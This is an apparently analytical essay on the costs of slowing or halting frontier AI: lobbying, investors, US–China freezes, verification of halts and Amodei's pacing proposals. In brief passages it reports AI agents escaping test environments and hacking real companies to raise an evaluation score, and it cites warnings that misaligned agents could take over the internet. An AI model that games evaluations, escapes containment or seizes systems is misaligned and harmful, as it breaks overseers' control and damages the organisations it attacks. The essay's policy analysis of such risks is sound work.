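A critic of the GM crop researcher's 2023 survey of several restrained technologies objected that none of the campaigns in it had faced companies willing to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying", and that policymakers hadn't seen any of the other technologies as uniquely important for competitiveness. The critic thought AI was more like the railways, and that campaigners would need a clear scientific consensus that it threatened human survival before they could make politicians treat it like CFCs.

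The researcher answered that the critic was confusing what companies could spend with what they did spend. Technology companies together spent only hundreds of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, and only part of that went to AI. Biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, but still lost in Europe. German energy companies had far more money at stake and also lost. On competitiveness, the researcher noted that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons vital to national security, and that President Reagan's security advisers had been reluctant about his arms control efforts in the 1980s. But the researcher agreed that AI was more strategically important than these examples.

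The critic replied with a figure of $957 million for technology lobbying in the United States in 2023, while accepting that the AI portion was smaller. This was far above the biotechnology figure but far below the critic's original claim of dozens of billions. That claim was never realistic, because all lobbying of the US federal government costs only a few billion dollars a year.

The money at stake has grown since then. Anthropic was worth about $5 billion when the researcher compared the two industries, and the valuation that investors anticipated in October 2026 was at least 360 times as high. The researcher judged that biotechnology companies had once lobbied harder than AI companies did in 2023, but warned that this might change quickly, and it probably has. Leading the Future's initial commitments for a single election were more than two-thirds of what biotechnology companies had spent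 on American lobbying in about five years, before adjusting for inflation.

The critic was also closer to the truth about competitiveness. Reagan and the Swedish government did face questions of security. By the researcher's own estimates, protest accounted for 20 to 40 percentage points of Reagan's move towards arms control, but only 5 to 15 points of the later treaties and 1 to 15 points of Sweden's decision to give up the bomb. The estimate for the European crop halt, where no rival's weapons were involved, is 30 to 50 points. The ranges are rough and overlap, but they suggest that protest achieves less when leaders are worried about an enemy.

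The critic expected the companies to use their wealth to resist restrictions and did not foresee that several of their leaders would ask for restrictions. Those requests weaken the argument about lobbying more than the argument about competitiveness, because a government that fears China may refuse a halt even if its own companies want one. The companies have also asked for much less than a halt. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks.

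## The case that restraint on frontier AI is cheaper than it looks

A halt to frontier AI that covered everyone, or that spared existing products, could cost much less than a company or country would lose by stopping alone.

### Existing models would stay in use

A halt to training stronger models would leave today's models on sale, and companies could keep making them cheaper to run, just as the test moratorium let warhead production continue. The GM crop researcher argued in 2023 that consumers would therefore give up little under such a halt.

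A halt on only the first stage of training would leave companies even more room to improve their models. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the next, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good answers to problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that the usual measure of pretraining, called loss, does not depend on reinforcement learning. His figures show how much the later stage can add. Three Claude models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss scored 127 and 149, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A cap on pretraining would have allowed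 all these gains, so companies would give up little under it, but it would also do little to limit capabilities.

Investors, however, have paid mostly for models that do not exist yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. If a halt cut the value of those shares by, hypothetically, a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10 per cent, even if every existing model stayed on sale. Eisenhower had no comparable worry in 1958, because few Americans' savings depended on the next generation of warheads.

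The fall would depend on how long investors expected the halt to last. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week training delay and announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have seen a short delay as a serious loss. They also knew that the company planned to start training in January, a reassurance they would not have in a halt with no end date.

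### A joint freeze could preserve the leader's advantage

In 1958, American scientists favoured a test halt partly because it would freeze their country's lead. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated AI slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a slowdown in the United States alone would hold China back to some extent. Chinese companies train models on the answers of stronger American ones (distillation), and they might also steal American models and training methods. If American models improved more slowly, these companies would have less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable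 precautions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by contrast, lists the loss of the American lead among the costs of its proposed treaty, which would prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until developers can do so safely. The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of limit. A freeze that holds each country at its present level preserves the gap between them, while a common ceiling lets the country that is behind keep working until it catches up.

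The kind of limit that suits the leader is therefore the one the follower has most reason to refuse. China has called the American companies' plans a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, so China would have to accept second place and still go without the chips. Britain insisted on getting American weapons secrets before it gave up testing, and China could ask for a similar concession.

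The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while it was behind, but its warheads probably already met most of its military needs. Chinese leaders can't be confident that their present models are good enough, because nobody knows what stronger ones will be able to do. They might still agree to restraint if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared the American lead.

Lifland and colleagues' argument partly avoids this problem, because slowing frontier development in the US would also slow Chinese developers who copy American models, whether or not China agreed. But this holds only while Chinese developers depend on those models. In July 2026, Axios reported that Chinese models that anyone can download were catching up with American ones.

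### A slowdown shared by every company

The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin immediately.

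The letter has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement as a company, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In Congress, Gottheimer backed the letter in *STATEMENT* (2026) after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

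Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, though *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could grow.

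Amodei opposes an outright halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), and Sacks opposed them.

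An example with invented numbers illustrates why companies that refuse to stop alone might accept a common limit. Suppose three AI companies each make $10 billion a year from their existing models. If all three train stronger models, each earns $15 billion and spends $3 billion on training, which leaves $12 billion. A company that stops alone loses many customers and keeps only $4 billion.

| What the companies do | One company's yearly profit | Compared with everyone training |
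|---|---|---|
| All three train stronger models | $12 billion | – |
| It stops alone | $4 billion | $8 billion less |
| All three stop | $10 billion | $2 billion less |
| It trains secretly while the others stop | $15 billion | $3 billion more |

Stopping alone costs a company four times as much as stopping together with its rivals. If a campaign could cost any company that continued $3 billion a year, each company would rather stop jointly than keep racing, but none would stop by itself.

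A joint halt could even increase the companies' profits. If training cost each company $6 billion instead of $3 billion, the race would leave each with $9 billion, less than each would earn if all three stopped. They might then want a government to stop them, since competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

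The example leaves out the stock market. A joint halt protects a company from losing customers to its rivals, but it cancels the growth that shareholders in all three companies have paid for. A shared slowdown is therefore a better deal for companies than for a president worried about share prices.

### Checking that the others have stopped

The last row of the table shows why companies might not trust a joint halt. Once the others have stopped, a company makes $5 billion more by training in secret than by keeping its word. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of more than $10 billion removes the expected gain. If they catch only one in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 billion, five times the company's yearly profit during the halt. When inspection is poor, an honest company has to expect that the others will cheat and that it will be the only one to stop.

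Many proposals for an international agreement rely on monitoring computing power, because a large training run needs many chips. Kaplan's account makes this approach look less reliable. He writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better training algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were writing AI laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods.

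A day after Kaplan's article, a contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that it seemed like very bad news for agreements based on computing power. One such plan, by Lifland's group, would publish new training methods and assumes that inspectors watch every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods would help secret projects. Another contributor replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and the strongest may have used more. The second contributor guessed that a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would still take about 10²⁶ with the latest methods.

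Even if that is right, the margin will shrink. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every nine months, a rate researchers once estimated for image recognition, the same model would need a sixteenth as much after three years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and watching more buildings, whereas better bomb designs do not make a seismometer network obsolete.

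Computing power also limits how fast researchers can improve the algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. With the same labour, halving *C* would slow progress by 27 per cent, and cutting it by nine-tenths would slow progress by about 65 per cent. Limits on research computing could therefore slow the very progress that makes training runs easier to hide. But a company that got 76 per cent more labour out of its AI systems would cancel the effect of the halving.

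Amodei relies more on people than on counting chips. He calls embedded evaluators with employee-like access the key step in verifying any commitment, and compares them to bank supervisors. Anthropic has already given access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of this access. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

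A rival company might accept METR's word, but the Chinese government would probably want to see the evidence, which is what Anthropic least wants to share. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Until such measures exist, a joint halt could disadvantage each country almost as much as halting alone.

### Narrower limits

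Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Reason magazine covered both in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would stop | What could continue |
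|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced AI development during a pause | Use of models without those traits |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI that builds better AI | Work on stronger models by human researchers |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one, for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Sales of the new model, and its use in other work |

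The bill would cost the companies by far the most. If Reason's headline is right that today's AI already has the precursor traits, the bill would also take away existing products. A halt would then no longer look cheap, because the main reason to think so is that people would keep those products.

Casar's narrower ban would let companies keep training and selling stronger models, so it looks less costly, but it would restrict the activity they now count on most, which is using AI to develop new AI. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, though Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the growth in computing power. Even if the share were half, a company that obeyed the ban would lose much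 of its recent gain in speed.

Lawmakers would also struggle to define what the ban covers. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Forbidding this would disrupt almost everything the company does, but exempting it might leave very little for the ban to cover.

Companies can also move their efforts to whatever a narrow rule leaves out. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic was concerned that companies would then have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A narrow limit may therefore cost companies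 little partly because it leaves much of the danger in place.

The waiting period is the least burdensome of the three proposals, although it would not be trivial for one company acting alone. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, or about nine to thirteen weeks. A law would impose the same wait on every American company, so none would fall behind another, though they could still lose ground to a Chinese rival.

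### Decision-makers who bear little of the cost

Some people can restrain AI without losing much themselves. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states and sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

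These votes fit the low-cost view well. A town that rejects a data centre gives up some tax revenue and construction work, but its residents can still use every AI model on the market. Investors elsewhere, who can't vote in the town, bear most of any loss.

For the same reason, such a vote may only move the building to a friendlier town or abroad. If enough places refuse, sites with enough power will become scarce and computing more expensive for everyone. Forty-one measures are probably too few to have that effect, and a company short of space would presumably cut its least profitable work before its frontier training.

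The European Union is in a similar position on a larger scale. It has few frontier developers, so its governments would give up little by banning the training of frontier models in Europe, but the ban would also prevent very little training. They could do more by restricting what American companies sell in Europe. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

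Using those powers to keep new models out would cost Europe more than a ban on training, because European businesses would lose tools that their competitors had. European governments kept GM seeds out of their fields but imported GM soya. They could similarly refuse to host frontier training and still buy the resulting models, but that would hardly slow frontier development. A threat to close the market might slow it, if American companies changed how they trained their models to keep European customers. But they might instead release a model late in Europe, or not at all.

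### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that even a pause meant to be short could become very expensive. He expects governments to keep extending it, because nobody can strictly prove that a new AI system is safe. Chips would also pile up during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, which would give governments another reason to wait. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 per cent.

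One of his examples is Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 turned into a permanent exit from nuclear power. He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he says governments later made permanent for tests above ground. That example is weaker because the nuclear powers resumed testing before they signed the 1963 treaty.

Barnett thinks a long pause would probably need something like a world government. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to go along with the others gets rich, and he expects a country that built AI while others held back to gain far more. Training also keeps getting cheaper. If a ban on chip production made computing eleven times as expensive, the usual fall in hardware prices could undo the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms, at the nine-month rate, would undo it in about two and a half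 years. To stop algorithms from improving, governments would have to police small experiments and the exchange of ideas, and Barnett fears this would lead to a global police state.

Barnett also points to the prosperity and medical progress that people would miss. Some philosophers accept a very long delay for a slightly better chance of a good distant future, but Barnett objects that this gives too little weight to people alive now.

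These losses are reasons to oppose an indefinite pause, and Barnett was uncertain about a brief one. They can also make a brief pause seem worse, because a president who thinks that six months will turn into twenty years has to count twenty years of losses before agreeing. A fixed end date, or a yearly decision on whether to renew it, such as Eisenhower insisted on, would make a halt easier to accept but also easier to abandon.

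One part of Barnett's case is weaker now than it was in 2023, when he found the arguments for an AI catastrophe abstract and unconnected to evidence about real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a higher score on an evaluation. No one was hurt, but the incident is concrete evidence about real systems.

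### Whether fear could outweigh the cost

A government might accept an expensive halt if continuing looked worse. In surveys that the GM crop researcher collected in 2023, about 45 per cent of Americans thought AI could cause human extinction, and more than half supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. Yet fewer than one in 200 called AI the most important political issue. The researcher points out that equally few people put Medicare or Social Security first, although voters care a lot about both. But politicians know from experience that voters will punish them for cutting pensions, and they have no such experience with AI. The data-centre votes aren't good evidence that voters would punish them over AI, because people who object to their electricity bills may not want to stop the technology.

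Public opinion can change quickly after a shock, even an unrelated one such as mad cow disease, which helped turn Europeans against GM food. An AI accident would be much more relevant to public opinion on AI. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After an event like that, a president might expect to lose more votes by letting AI companies continue than by letting share prices fall.

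An accident could also lower the cost of restraint, as Fukushima may have done in Germany. OpenAI's response in July is some evidence of this. Altman said that the break-in had forced the company to pause its training, so a company under heavy competitive pressure did stop for a time once it saw the danger in its own systems. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely.

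The same accident might make military leaders more afraid of a rival. Agents that can break into companies by themselves are dangerous, but they are also useful to an intelligence agency, whereas nobody wanted a damaged reactor as a weapon. A government that had just seen what the agents could do might be even less willing to let a rival have better ones. Restraint would therefore require both Washington and Beijing to fear the technology more than they fear each other, unless one of them was willing to stop alone.
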